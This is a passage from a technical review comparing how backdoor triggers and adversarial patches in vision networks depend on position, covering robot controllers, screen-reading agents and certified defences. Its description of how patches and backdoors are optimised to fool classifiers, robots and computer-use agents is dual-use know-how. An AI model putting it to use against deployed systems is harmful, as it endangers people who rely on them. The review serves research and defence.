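They call r_l the backdoor direction. If it represents the trigger, adding it to the tokens of a clean image should make the network classify the image as the target class. Across 33 models, this happened for 93.7 percent of images when they added it to all tokens, and for 67.6 percent when they changed only the class token. They also altered the weights so that the network could no longer add anything along this direction. The attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent on average, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. This suggests that a single direction was necessary for the backdoor in most of the models.

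This doesn't mean that the trigger works at any position. The difference for all tokens has a separate entry for every cell, so it contains the trigger's training position, and adding it to a clean image recreates the trigger's effect in the same cells. The class token has no separate entries for cells, but position information could still have determined whether the trigger's signal reached it.

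For fixed patterns in one part of the image, adding the difference to all tokens worked from the earliest layers, but changing only the class token had little effect until later layers. For changes spread over the whole image, the class token carried the signal in earlier layers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect widespread changes in each cell separately, whereas fixed patterns need "more position-dependent detection mechanisms".

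Another possible reason for the delay is that a local trigger supplies evidence in only a few cells, so its signal may need more layers of attention to dominate the class token. Moving the triggers would have distinguished the two explanations, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not do this. If the direction appeared in the trigger's new cell but not in the class token, the network would still be detecting the pattern and discarding the response later. If it appeared in neither, detection itself would depend on position.

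### How well current designs tolerate shifts

Work on making transformers less sensitive to small shifts has concentrated on movements of the whole image. *Alias-Free ViT* removes the position vectors and replaces the single step of 16 pixels with several smaller ones, each with a filter against aliasing. It also uses a form of attention that can be written as

output = Q · f(KᵀV)

where each row of the matrices Q, K and V belongs to one cell, and f is any function. Each entry of KᵀV is a sum over all cells. When the image shifts cyclically by whole cells, the terms of the sum change order but the total stays the same. The paper proves that the total also survives smaller shifts if there is no aliasing. Q moves with the image, so the output does too.

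The table compares three versions of the transformer XCiT-Small on ImageNet. Consistency here is measured under random cyclic shifts. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Worst-case accuracy | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
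| Ordinary | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 69 |
| Grid chosen by content | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 98 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 487 |

The alias-free version therefore loses little accuracy but takes seven times as long to train. It was also the most robust when the researchers moved a cropped square across the photograph by up to 6 pixels, as a camera would. An ordinary ViT lost the most accuracy in that test, but for shifts of at most one pixel it did better than three transformers with more elaborate designs, including Swin and the ordinary XCiT.

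Greater robustness to shifts could let a backdoor trigger work in more positions, because a network that has no position vectors and treats shifted images alike has fewer ways to restrict a trigger to one place. *Alias-Free ViT* did not test backdoors, so whether this happens in practice remains an open question.

*Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested DINOv2, a widely used transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. The paper shifted a cropped view by 1, 4 and 8 pixels, undid the shift in the resulting features, and compared them. Features from SeeFine, a method that extracts finer features from the same frozen network, were more consistent than the original features at all three distances. Researchers are therefore still trying to reduce sensitivity to shifts smaller than a cell.

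Larger movements can have little effect. *What DINO saw* (2026) shifted images cyclically, reversed the shift in DINOv2's features, and used a linear layer to label each part of the image. The score, where 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. A version without position vectors scored 0.757 with and without the shift, and a third version, which represents position through the distances between cells, scored 0.769 both times.

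DINOv2's features contain information about absolute position, but the linear layer had apparently learned to ignore it. According to the paper, this should happen when there is enough training data for the effects of position to average out, but problems can arise when data are scarce. A trigger that stays in one cell throughout training resembles the scarce-data case, however many images contain it, because it never appears anywhere else.

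## Why do some adversarial patches work anywhere and others only where they were made?

Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial patch can only exploit what the network already responds to. Whether the patch works in other positions depends largely on whether the attacker moved it around while optimising it. In several experiments, patches optimised at a single position failed when shifted by one pixel, while patches optimised at random positions worked across most of the image.

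### One position or an average over many

Brown and colleagues optimise a patch for its average effect over many images, locations and transformations. An attacker can instead optimise it for one image at one location. Both methods improve the patch in many small steps. Brown and colleagues use new images and locations at each step, so changes that help at most locations accumulate, while changes that help at one location but hurt at others tend to cancel out.

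A simplified calculation shows what the attacker gains and loses. Suppose that a patch at location l raises the score of the target class by

(c + u_l) · p

where the vector c is the same everywhere and u_l differs from one location to the next. Let c have length 1 and every u_l length 3, and let all these vectors be at right angles to each other, as independent random vectors with many components nearly are. The limits on pixel brightness keep the patch at length 1. The best patch for l₀ alone then points in the direction of c + u_l₀, and the best patch for the average over a great many locations points in the direction of c.

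| Patch optimised for | Effect at l₀ | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| l₀ only | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Average over many locations | 1 | 1 |

If the effect has to reach 2 to change the network's prediction, the first patch works only at l₀. The attacker has to make the second patch larger or stronger before it works at all, but it then works at every location. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found that a patch for all images and locations has to be considerably larger than one for a single image and location.

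In a real network, c corresponds to features that the network detects in many places. Weight sharing applies the same filters everywhere, and training on photographs with objects in different positions teaches the later layers to treat the filters' responses similarly wherever they occur. The vector u_l stands for details specific to one location, such as how the patch lines up with the subsampling grid, how far it is from the zeros at the border, and which weights a dense layer has for that location. If the attacker uses only one photograph, these details also include the pixels around the patch.

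### Features and accidents

In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) made patches of both kinds for Inception v3, a convolutional network. The patches were 42 pixels wide and covered about 2 percent of the image. They first optimised each patch for one photograph and one place near a corner, away from the main object, and let pixel values exceed the range that an image file can store. The network gave the target class its highest score in 91 percent of attempts.

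Shifting such a patch by one pixel made the network return to the original class with high confidence. Moving the patch to another photograph also failed, unless a border of the original picture moved with it. The patch therefore depended on its surroundings as well as its position. This is plausible in a convolutional network, because filters near the edge of the patch cover pixels from both the patch and the photograph.

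Karmon and colleagues then made patches for 14 target classes, using a new photograph and a random location at every step. They tested the patches at every second pixel of 100 other photographs. On average, the network gave the target class a probability of at least 0.9 at 83 percent of the locations, and it no longer chose the original class at 97 percent of them.

In the bottom right corner, however, the patch worked less well than in most places. The target class was the top answer in 89 percent of the tests there, but it reached a probability of 0.9 in only 43 percent. With ordinary pixel values, it was the top answer in 74 percent. Zero padding may contribute to the weaker results in the corner, and so may the optimisation, since few random placements fall close to a corner.

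Many of the patches made for random locations contained recognisable parts of the target class, such as fur or eyes, and some looked like a miniature of it. This fits the idea that the patches rely on features the network learned from photographs. Success also depended heavily on the target class. With ordinary pixel values, a baseball patch succeeded on more than 90 percent of the images in most of the classes tested, while a volcano patch rarely succeeded on more than 20 percent. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive local structure are easier to imitate in a small square than classes defined by their overall shape.

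Brown and colleagues found that a photograph of a toaster, pasted at random locations, made the network classify images as a toaster far less often than their optimised patches of the same size did. They also optimised a patch on four networks and found that it could fool a fifth. Such a patch is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one network, so this result is further evidence that averaging favours shared features.

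Brown and colleagues explain the effect by salience. A classifier must name one object even when an image contains several, so it learns to pick out the most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by gradually changing all the pixels in patched images until the network gave the original class again. Many of the necessary changes lay outside the patch, and in some images the patch hardly changed. They conclude that the network often does not treat the patch as the main cause of its answer.

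This evidence is limited because the steps follow the gradient, which measures the effect of small changes to each pixel. If a patch raises a response far above the level needed to decide the classification, small changes to the patch's pixels have little effect, even though removing it would restore the correct answer. The test therefore shows where small changes most easily correct the classification, which may not be where the error comes from.

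### Matching the placement rule

An attacker may also choose positions by a rule that depends on the image. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) compared placing the patch where ResNet50 was most sensitive to the image, where it was least sensitive, and at random. They measured this sensitivity, or saliency, by the gradient of the score for the image's own class. They made patches under each of the three rules and tested them under all three. The table gives the percentage of images that the network assigned to the target class, for 15 target classes of medium difficulty.

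| Rule during optimisation | Tested at most salient place | Tested at random place | Tested at least salient place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most salient | 88.8 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
| Random | 89.7 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Least salient | 72.9 | 65.3 | 88.5 |

Fendley and colleagues conclude that patches generally work best when they are placed by the same rule in testing as in optimisation. In this table, the advantage is clear only at the least salient places. At the most salient places, patches optimised at random positions did slightly better than patches optimised for those places. For the 15 hardest target classes, using the same rule again helped most at the least salient places, where it raised success from 24 to 50 percent.

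The least salient places may often lie near the border, where fewer units depend on each pixel. If so, a patch optimised there could use the zero padding, which would not help it in the middle of the image. But the least salient places also tend to contain plain background, so the experiment does not separate the effect of position from that of the surroundings.

Random placement did little to weaken the patches in this experiment, but random rotation involved a larger trade-off. Patches that Fendley and colleagues optimised over a wider range of angles worked better on average but less well at their best angle. They suggest that different parts of the patch compete when it has to work at many angles. Weight sharing could explain why position differs from rotation, because the network applies the same filters at every position but not at every angle.

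The cost of random placement is larger in comparison with a patch made for exactly one position. Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022), in *Suppress with a Patch*, attacked YOLOv3, a convolutional object detector, with patches 100 pixels wide on images 416 pixels wide. The aim was to make the detector miss every object in the image. They calculated the success rate as the average over all images of

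max(0, 1 − N_patch / N_white)

where N_patch is the number of objects the detector finds with the adversarial patch and N_white is the number it finds with a plain white square in the same place. If it finds ten objects with the white square and two with the patch, the score is 0.8. Objects that the square merely covers are missing from both counts, so they do not raise the score.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues kept a patch at the centre throughout optimisation. It scored 95 percent there, but about 18 percent after a shift of one pixel. Patches optimised at random positions scored 72 to 74 percent, and those optimised within a window around the centre that grew during optimisation scored 68 to 69 percent.

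The patch for random positions was more than 20 points less effective than the fixed patch at its own position. The fixed patch's sharp fall after a shift of one pixel suggests that alignment matters in YOLOv3, which makes predictions on grids that subsample the image by factors of 8, 16 and 32. Shifting the patch by exactly 32 pixels would test this, because it would restore the alignment but not the position. Under the rules of Fendley and colleagues, by contrast, the chosen position varied from image to image, so no patch could be optimised for a single alignment with the grid.

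Making patches robust to further changes also made them less effective. When Pavlitskaya and colleagues prepared patches for printing by also varying their size, angle and colours, the score with random placement was 56 percent.

### Mapping every position

*LaVAN* mapped how well 14 patches worked at different positions in 100 photographs. Kimhi and colleagues did this on a larger scale in their PatchMap benchmark, using a grid of positions two pixels apart. Their patches come from *ImageNet-Patch*, by Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), who optimised one patch for each of ten target classes on three convolutional networks at once. At each optimisation step, they rotated the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction.

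Each patch is 50 pixels wide and the images are 224 pixels wide, so, ignoring rotation, a patch never came closer than 19 pixels to the border during optimisation. In about 39 percent of the positions where the whole patch fits into the image, it is closer to the border than that. PatchMap therefore partly tests whether the patches transfer to new positions. It also shrinks them to 25 and 10 pixels, sizes that Pintor and colleagues did not optimise them for.

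Kimhi and colleagues describe the benchmark as exhaustive, with 50,000 photographs, ten patches and three sizes, or 1.5 million combinations. But they report only about 110 million runs of the network, and a complete map takes roughly 10,000 runs for each combination. That would be enough for about 11,000 combinations, so the published averages may come from a small part of the 1.5 million.

The table shows the reported percentage of images that had at least one position where the patch changed the label. The results are for the patches that target "plate" and "electric guitar", tested on a ResNet-50 that was not one of the three networks used to make them.

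| Patch width | Share of image covered | Plate | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0 | 84 | 94 |
| 25 pixels | 1.2 | 79 | 82 |
| 10 pixels | 0.2 | 69 | 71 |

The smallest patch covers 100 of 50,176 pixels, which is 0.2 percent, not the 2 percent that Kimhi and colleagues state. Even a square this small can change the label of most images, but the attacker can choose from more than 11,000 positions. If a patch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding at each position, independently of the others, it would succeed at one or more positions in 69 percent of images. Neighbouring positions are not independent, so this calculation does not explain the result, but it does show that success at the best position is weak evidence of success at a typical one.

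Which of the two patches works better depends on the measure. At 50 pixels, the guitar patch succeeded in at least one position in more images, but the plate patch changed the label more often at random positions (39 percent versus 32 percent).

Kimhi and colleagues then looked for a way to choose a good position without access to the attacked network. They used a segmentation network to estimate the probability S that each pixel belongs to an object, and placed the patch where the sum of S over the pixels it covered was largest. They compared this rule with random placement and with the best of four fixed positions around the centre. The table shows the percentage of correct labels that the 50-pixel plate patch changed.

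| Network | Random | Fixed | Guided by segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39 | 32 | 46 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36 | 31 | 39 |
| ResNet-18 | 57 | 46 | 63 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48 | 41 | 55 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37 | 35 | 43 |

For the four ordinary networks in this table, the guided rule beat random placement by 6.5 points on average, somewhat less than the 8 points that Kimhi and colleagues give. It beat the fixed positions by about 13 points. With the patch shrunk to 25 pixels, it beat random placement on ResNet-50 by only 2 points.

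### Deceiving the network or covering the object

The guided rule places the patch where it hides as much of the object as possible. Since PatchMap counts any changed label as a success, the same rule might also make a plain grey square more successful. Kimhi and colleagues say the patch should hurt the classifier by hiding pixels it needs, but they did not test a plain square as a control.

The results for the adversarially trained network, which learned from manipulated images, suggest that the pattern's intended effect can be a small part of the score. At random positions, the patch changed this network's label almost as often as it changed the ordinary ResNet-50's. Pintor and colleagues tested the same patches on three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, which lost accuracy much as ordinary networks did but almost never reported the target class. Covering part of the image may account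 for much of this lost accuracy, though an optimised pattern could also disturb a network in ways that a grey square would not.

PatchMap's data could help answer the question, because its files record the predicted class at every position. A map that counted only predictions of the target class would exclude nearly all errors caused only by covering the object. It would still be an imperfect measure of deception, since hiding the object also makes it easier for the patch to produce the target class. Comparing this map with one for a plain square would show whether the optimised pattern has favourable positions of its own or works best on top of the object.

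Other studies include such controls. Pavlitskaya and colleagues include a white square in their score, and squares of other colours gave similar results. Pintor and colleagues tested both random and optimised patches on 127 networks. The fall from 95 to 18 percent in YOLOv3 therefore reflects the pattern's dependence on position, not a change in what the square covers.

### Patches that stop a robot

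In a robot, a wrong reading of the camera image leads to a wrong movement, and the next image then shows the result. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, attacked world action models, robot controllers that learn to predict how a scene will change together with the robot's own actions. An encoder first turns the camera image x into a compact representation E(x). Lu and colleagues had access to this encoder and optimised a patch to maximise

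average of ‖E(x with patch) − E(x)‖₁

which is the total change in the representation. They averaged over six images from a single task, but kept the patch in the upper left corner throughout.

The patch was 81 pixels wide in a camera view 224 pixels wide. It reduced the success rate of a robot controller called FastWAM from 97.65 percent to zero on 40 simulated tasks, such as placing a bowl. A patch of random pixels in the same place reduced the success rate to 81.45 percent. Lu and colleagues then tested the other three corners, both with a new patch optimised for each corner and with the original patch moved there unchanged. The table gives the robot's success rate in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

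| Corner | Random pixels | Patch optimised there | Patch moved from upper left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 81.45 | 0 | 0 (not moved) |
| Upper right | 97.55 | 0 | 93.50 |
| Lower left | 96.20 | 0 | 94.85 |
| Lower right | 93.80 | 0 | 95.00 |

An effective patch thus exists for every corner, but the one made for the upper left is almost harmless in the others. In the lower right, the robot did slightly better with the moved patch than with random pixels. Covering the upper left corner with random pixels also harmed these tasks more than covering any other corner.

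The experiment does not show whether the patch failed because it was in a different corner or because it was out of line with the encoder's grid. The encoder reduces the 224-pixel view to 14 cells in each direction, or one cell for every 16 pixels. Lu and colleagues moved the patch by 143 pixels, one pixel less than nine cells. In *LaVAN* and in the experiment with YOLOv3, a shift of one pixel was enough to disable a patch made for a single position. Moving the patch by 128 pixels, or eight cells, would keep it aligned with the grid and still take it well away from its original corner.

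The patch's effect depended much less on the scene than on position. It was optimised on six images of one task but worked in all 40 tasks, and it reduced the success rates of two other controllers to between 1 and 2 percent. Lu and colleagues found that it changed the encoder's output in almost the same way whatever the task, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the changes, compared with 0.60 for random pixels. Varying the images during optimisation made the patch work across scenes, but nothing in the optimisation favoured a patch that would work at other positions.

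The patch's influence also spread far beyond the corner. Before the encoder's attention layer, less than 1 percent of the change in the representation (measured by its squared size) lay outside the patch's area. The share was 71 percent after that layer and 79 percent in the final output. With random pixels, the share stayed at about 1 percent. Lu and colleagues traced the spread to simultaneous changes in the attention weights and in the values that attention combines. Restoring either one to its clean state removed most of the spread.

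A patch can therefore affect the whole image and still depend on its exact position. The layers before attention have to turn its pixels into the right local pattern, and moving the patch may prevent that. Measuring the same shares for a moved patch would show whether it fails before the attention layer or within it.

### Random placement and chosen places in robot control

Other robot studies do vary the position during optimisation. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made patches for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. They randomly varied the patch's position, rotation and skew during optimisation, and rewarded it for drawing the model's attention wherever it was. In simulation, a patch made on one model reduced another model's success rate from 98.25 to 5.75 percent.

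This design resembles that of Brown and colleagues, but the tests did not measure whether the patch works regardless of position. For each group of tasks, the researchers chose the patch's position in advance so that it would not cover the objects. Moving the finished patch across the camera view, as in the test of FastWAM, would show how well it works elsewhere.

Random placement also does not guarantee that a patch will work on a very different model. *TAPDreamer* tested a patch made this way on FastWAM, and the robot still completed 76.55 percent of the tasks, only about 5 points fewer than with random pixels.

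In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and looked for one good place to put the patch. They used the model's attention to find the part of the image most relevant to the instruction, then optimised a patch for that place using the first few frames of the task. Patches worked better in places chosen this way than in random ones. But any square put there is likely to hide something important, and the comparison did not include a plain square.

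Wang and colleagues also printed a patch 18 centimetres wide and mounted it in view of a fixed overhead camera. The robot's success rate fell from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another. A printed patch will almost never land on exactly the intended pixels, so a pattern as sensitive to position as the ones in *LaVAN* should have failed. Either this patch tolerated small shifts, or a large, colourful board disturbs the robot whatever is printed on it. Testing a plain board of the same size would help decide between these explanations.

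### Patches on a screen

A web page gives an attacker more control over position than a physical scene does, because its layout can keep an image at the same coordinates. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. They put a 700-by-500-pixel patch at the same place on the page during optimisation and in their main tests. Their goal at this stage was to make the model output a particular text.

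The finished patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original place, but in none of 96 attempts at the other eight places in a three-by-three grid. Random patches did not produce the text reliably, and ordinary pieces of screenshots never produced it. Covering part of the page is unlikely to explain the patch's effect, because that would hardly make a model write one specific text.

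*AgentHijack* did not optimise a patch over random positions, so the result doesn't show that a patch for screen-reading agents must depend on position. An attacker may have little need for a patch that works anywhere while pages appear in a fixed layout. But resizing the window or scrolling the page would move the image, and even small changes in how the browser displays it seem to have weakened the attack in some tests.

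### Patches and triggers compared

In convolutional networks, adversarial patches and backdoor triggers often fail after a shift of a pixel or two if the attacker used only one position during optimisation or training, but they work almost anywhere if the attacker varied the position. This sensitivity probably comes from the network, because subsampling changes the response to any small pattern when it moves, whether the attacker optimised the pattern or trained the network to detect it. Zero padding and dense layers also affect both attacks.

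How much success an attack loses by working everywhere seems to depend more on the method. Varying the position during training barely reduced the success of the butterfly trigger in ResNet-18, but it lowered the score of the patch against YOLOv3 by more than 20 points. Backdoor training can adjust millions of weights so that the network detects one pattern in many places. A patch attack can adjust only the patch's pixels, 30,000 values in this case, and the same values have to work at every position. The networks, tasks and scores also differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

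The method also determines what the pattern can look like. A trigger can be a plain grey square three pixels wide, because the network learns during training to associate it with the target class. An adversarial patch has to use features the network already has, so patches for random positions often resemble their target class and usually have to be larger.

A backdoor trigger trained at only one position should also have a better chance of working at new positions than a patch optimised at only one position. Optimising the patch favours patterns that exploit incidental features of that position. Training the backdoor often does little to stop the network from responding to the trigger elsewhere, except to avoid false alarms.

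Results from vision transformers partly support this. A trigger trained in one central cell worked in nearly all cells, whereas the patches of Gu and colleagues lost most of their effect on DeiT-small when shifted by exactly one cell. But each of those patches came from a single photograph, while the network learned the trigger from many. Other triggers in the same kind of transformer worked in only a few cells, so a fixed trigger doesn't always have this advantage.

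A direct comparison would use two copies of one network, one clean and one with a backdoor trained at a single position. Researchers would optimise a patch for the clean copy, using many photographs and keeping the patch at the trigger's size and position. They would then move the patch and the trigger to neighbouring pixels and to distant parts of the image, and map how often each produces the target class, with a plain square as a control. If both failed at the same alignments, the network would probably be the cause. If the trigger kept working where the patch failed, the difference would come from the method of attack.

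## Which defences depend on where the trigger sits?

Flipping or re-padding an image can disable a trigger that works in only one place, but not one that the network has learned to recognise despite those changes. Other defences also rely on assumptions about the trigger's position.

| Defence | Designed against | Assumption about position |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the network for a trigger | Triggers | One pattern in one place changes nearly every image |
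| Masking all positions in turn | Patches | The patch may be anywhere but fits under a mask |
| Voting among local views | Patches | The patch may be anywhere but reaches few votes |
| Training on patched images | Patches | Training covers the positions an attacker will use |
| Dropping cells in a transformer | Either | The pattern fills only a few cells |
| Shuffling cells in a transformer | Either | The pattern fails in most other cells |

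### Searching a network for a trigger

Someone who downloads a trained network cannot see whether it contains a backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, test for one by finding the smallest pattern that makes the network assign almost any image to a given class. They insert a pattern Δ into an image x through a mask m:

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it. For each class t, they then look for the mask and pattern that minimise

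ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network f assigns the altered images to class t. The second is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of replaced pixels. They adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still changes the label of more than 99 percent of the images.

A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small mask. The defence scores each mask by dividing its distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. It flags small masks that score above 2. For example, if the median mask has 80 pixels, the median distance is 10, and one class needs only 12 pixels, that class scores 68 / 14.8, or 4.6.

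The search can place the mask anywhere in the image, so the defender doesn't have to know the trigger's position, but it must use the same mask for every image. A small mask should work only near the training position if the network detects the trigger at a fixed position. If the network detects it anywhere, equally small masks should work in many places, and the search may return any of them. A trigger that works everywhere should therefore be no harder to detect, though the recovered position would reveal little about where the attacker put it.

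Wang and colleagues tested six networks with backdoors, all ending in dense layers. In the first four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. The last two used Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular units in the network. The table also shows attack success and accuracy, in percent, before and after removing the backdoor.

| Network | Planted size (pixels) | Recovered size | Same place? | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
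|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | Yes | 99.9 → 0.6 | 98.5 → 97.7 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | Yes | 97.4 → 0.1 | 96.5 → 92.9 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 | Yes | 97.2 → 6.7 | 97.5 → 97.9 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 | Yes | 97.0 → 6.1 | 95.7 → 97.4 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | No | 99.9 → 3.7 | 70.8 → 79.2 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | No | 97.6 → 0.0 | 71.4 → 78.8 |

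The search flagged the right class in all six backdoored networks and no class in the clean versions. It also flagged 23 harmless classes in the YouTube network and one in a Trojan Attack network. The matching positions in the first four networks are what we would expect from fixed-position detectors. In the Trojan Attack networks, the recovered pattern differed from the planted one in appearance as well as position, so the result doesn't show that the planted trigger would work in other positions.

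To remove a backdoor, Wang and colleagues put the recovered trigger on a fifth of a set of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on this set once. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 points and rose in four of the networks.

Another method switches off the units that respond most to the recovered trigger, so it depends more on how closely that trigger matches the planted one. In the Trojan Attack network with the square, it reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1 percent, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3 percent of the time. The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the recovered trigger can also differ between runs of the search, which makes removing the backdoor less effective.

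### When the trigger has several positions

In a further test on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues trained one network with nine triggers, identical white squares at different positions, all targeting the same class. The first round of search and removal eliminated only one of them. After three rounds, each succeeded less than 5 percent of the time.

The network had therefore learned more than one response to the trigger, and a single correction could not remove them all. But the second and third rounds eliminated the other eight triggers, so some positions probably shared a response. Putting the recovered trigger at random positions during removal might make one round enough, which would be easy to test.

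*A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022) states that Neural Cleanse cannot handle triggers of varied size, shape and location, and that a later method, TABOR, can. The claim about location is too strong, because repeated searches with Neural Cleanse handled all nine positions. Size was a clearer limit, since on traffic-sign images 32 pixels wide, detection failed when the trigger was more than 14 pixels wide. The mask for the backdoor class was then no smaller than the masks for the other classes.

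The detector in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* assumes instead that the trigger's position varied during training and that the trigger now works anywhere. It also assumes that part of the pattern is enough to activate the backdoor. A trigger kept in one corner during training can violate the first assumption, as the paper's fixed butterfly trigger did.

### Masking every possible position

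Certified defences against patches prove that a model will label a given image correctly whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, as long as the patch is no larger than a stated size.

A defence can mask every possible patch position in turn. As *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes, at least one mask in the set must completely cover the patch, wherever it sits. A patch 32 pixels wide has 193 possible horizontal positions in an image 224 pixels wide. A mask 64 pixels wide can cover the patch at 33 of those positions, so six masks in each direction are enough, or 36 in total.

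The defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, solves this with a second round of masks. Its guarantee applies to a clean image x with label y if

f(x with masks M₁ and M₂) = y for every pair M₁, M₂

Now suppose that an attacker adds a patch, and that mask M* covers it. The defender first applies each mask alone:

- If all the answers agree, they are correct, because the answer under M* is correct.
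- If they disagree, the defender takes each dissenting version and adds every second mask in turn. A version with a wrong label changes its answer when M* is added. The version that already has M* gives y under every second mask, so only the correct label can survive.

With 36 masks, checking an image takes 666 runs of the network, one for each mask and one for each of the 630 pairs of masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) gives the same number for its tests.

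The proof covers a patch at any position, but its condition is hard to meet if two masks can hide most of the object. On traffic signs, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 percent of test images for one network and 4.8 percent for another, with patches covering 2.4 percent of the image. After training to handle masks, the networks reached 53.5 and 60.0 percent, while their accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. These results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per network.

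An ordinary certificate of this kind also requires a clean image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that the same check always fails on an image whose patch has already changed the label, because the version under M* gets the original label and the unmasked image does not. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks at once, so that the defender can certify some images after an attack. On ImageNet photographs that the network misclassified because of a 16-pixel patch, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1 percent, while PatchCURE, a more efficient relative of PatchCleanser, certified none.

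### Counting local votes

The other certified approach limits how much of the image each part of the network can use. For example, a row of 12 cells has ten units with receptive fields three cells wide, and each unit casts one vote for a class. A patch that fills one cell reaches at most three units, wherever it is, so in the worst case three votes switch to the attacker's class.

| Image | Votes without patch | Votes with worst patch | Certified? |
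|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog | 9 dog, 1 cat | 6 dog, 4 cat | Yes |
| Unclear dog | 7 dog, 3 cat | 4 dog, 6 cat | No |

An image is certified only if the correct class leads by more than twice the number of votes the patch can affect, which here means by more than six. If the receptive fields were seven cells wide, there would be only six votes, and a patch near the middle could affect all of them, so no image could be certified.

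Global average pooling alone does not limit a patch's influence, because a single cell can contribute an arbitrarily large value. If nine cells each give 1 for "dog" and the tenth gives 20 for "cat", the averages are 0.9 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", so the network predicts "cat". If each cell casts one vote instead, "dog" wins nine to one. However, small local views may not contain enough of an object to identify it.

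Smoothing defences apply the same principle to a whole network. They classify many copies of an image, each showing only a small part of it, and count the votes. The next table compares certified defences on ImageNet for patches covering 2 percent of the image, or 32 by 32 pixels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for PatchCleanser, PatchGuard and Clipped BagNet, and the others come from Zhou and colleagues. The defences use different underlying networks.

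| Defence | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser with a transformer | Masks | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| PatchCURE | Masks | 81.4 | 53.4 |
| MRCert | Masks | 81.3 | 39.5 |
| VOT | Smoothing | 71.4 | 41.2 |
| ViP | Smoothing | 70.8 | 41.4 |
| S-ViT | Smoothing | 69.3 | 38.3 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | Small receptive fields | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Clipped BagNet | Small receptive fields | 49.5 | 7.1 |

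Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies. PatchCleanser's masking lowers the transformer's clean accuracy by only 0.9 points, from 84.8 to 83.9 percent. Restricting the network to local views lowers clean accuracy far more.

Lyu and colleagues report a higher certified accuracy, 75.5 percent, for CertMask itself, which uses a single round of masks. They prove that every possible patch lies under at least k masks, but not that the final vote among the masked versions always selects the correct class. This figure therefore has weaker support than those for two rounds of masks.

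This reasoning does not depend on how the network learned to respond to the patch, so in principle the guarantees of masking and voting extend to a backdoor trigger that fits within the size limit, if the backdoored network still meets the condition on the clean image. Lyu and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues tested these defences only against patches, so it is unclear how many images they would certify for a backdoored network.

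### Training against patches in their worst position

A network can also learn to resist patches by training on them. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) optimised both the pixels and the position of each training patch. After every change to the pixels, they tried moving the patch two pixels up, down, left and right, and made the move that increased the network's error most. Half the images in each training step had patches.

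The tests used CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, with 8-pixel-wide patches on 32-pixel-wide images. The patches stayed outside the central 10 by 10 pixels to avoid hiding the object. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network misclassified after up to 33 attempts to make a patch for each image, so lower figures are better.

| Patches in training | CIFAR-10: fixed | Random | Optimised | Signs: fixed | Random | Optimised |
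|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| Fixed position | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Random position | 51.0 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Optimised position | 27.9 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

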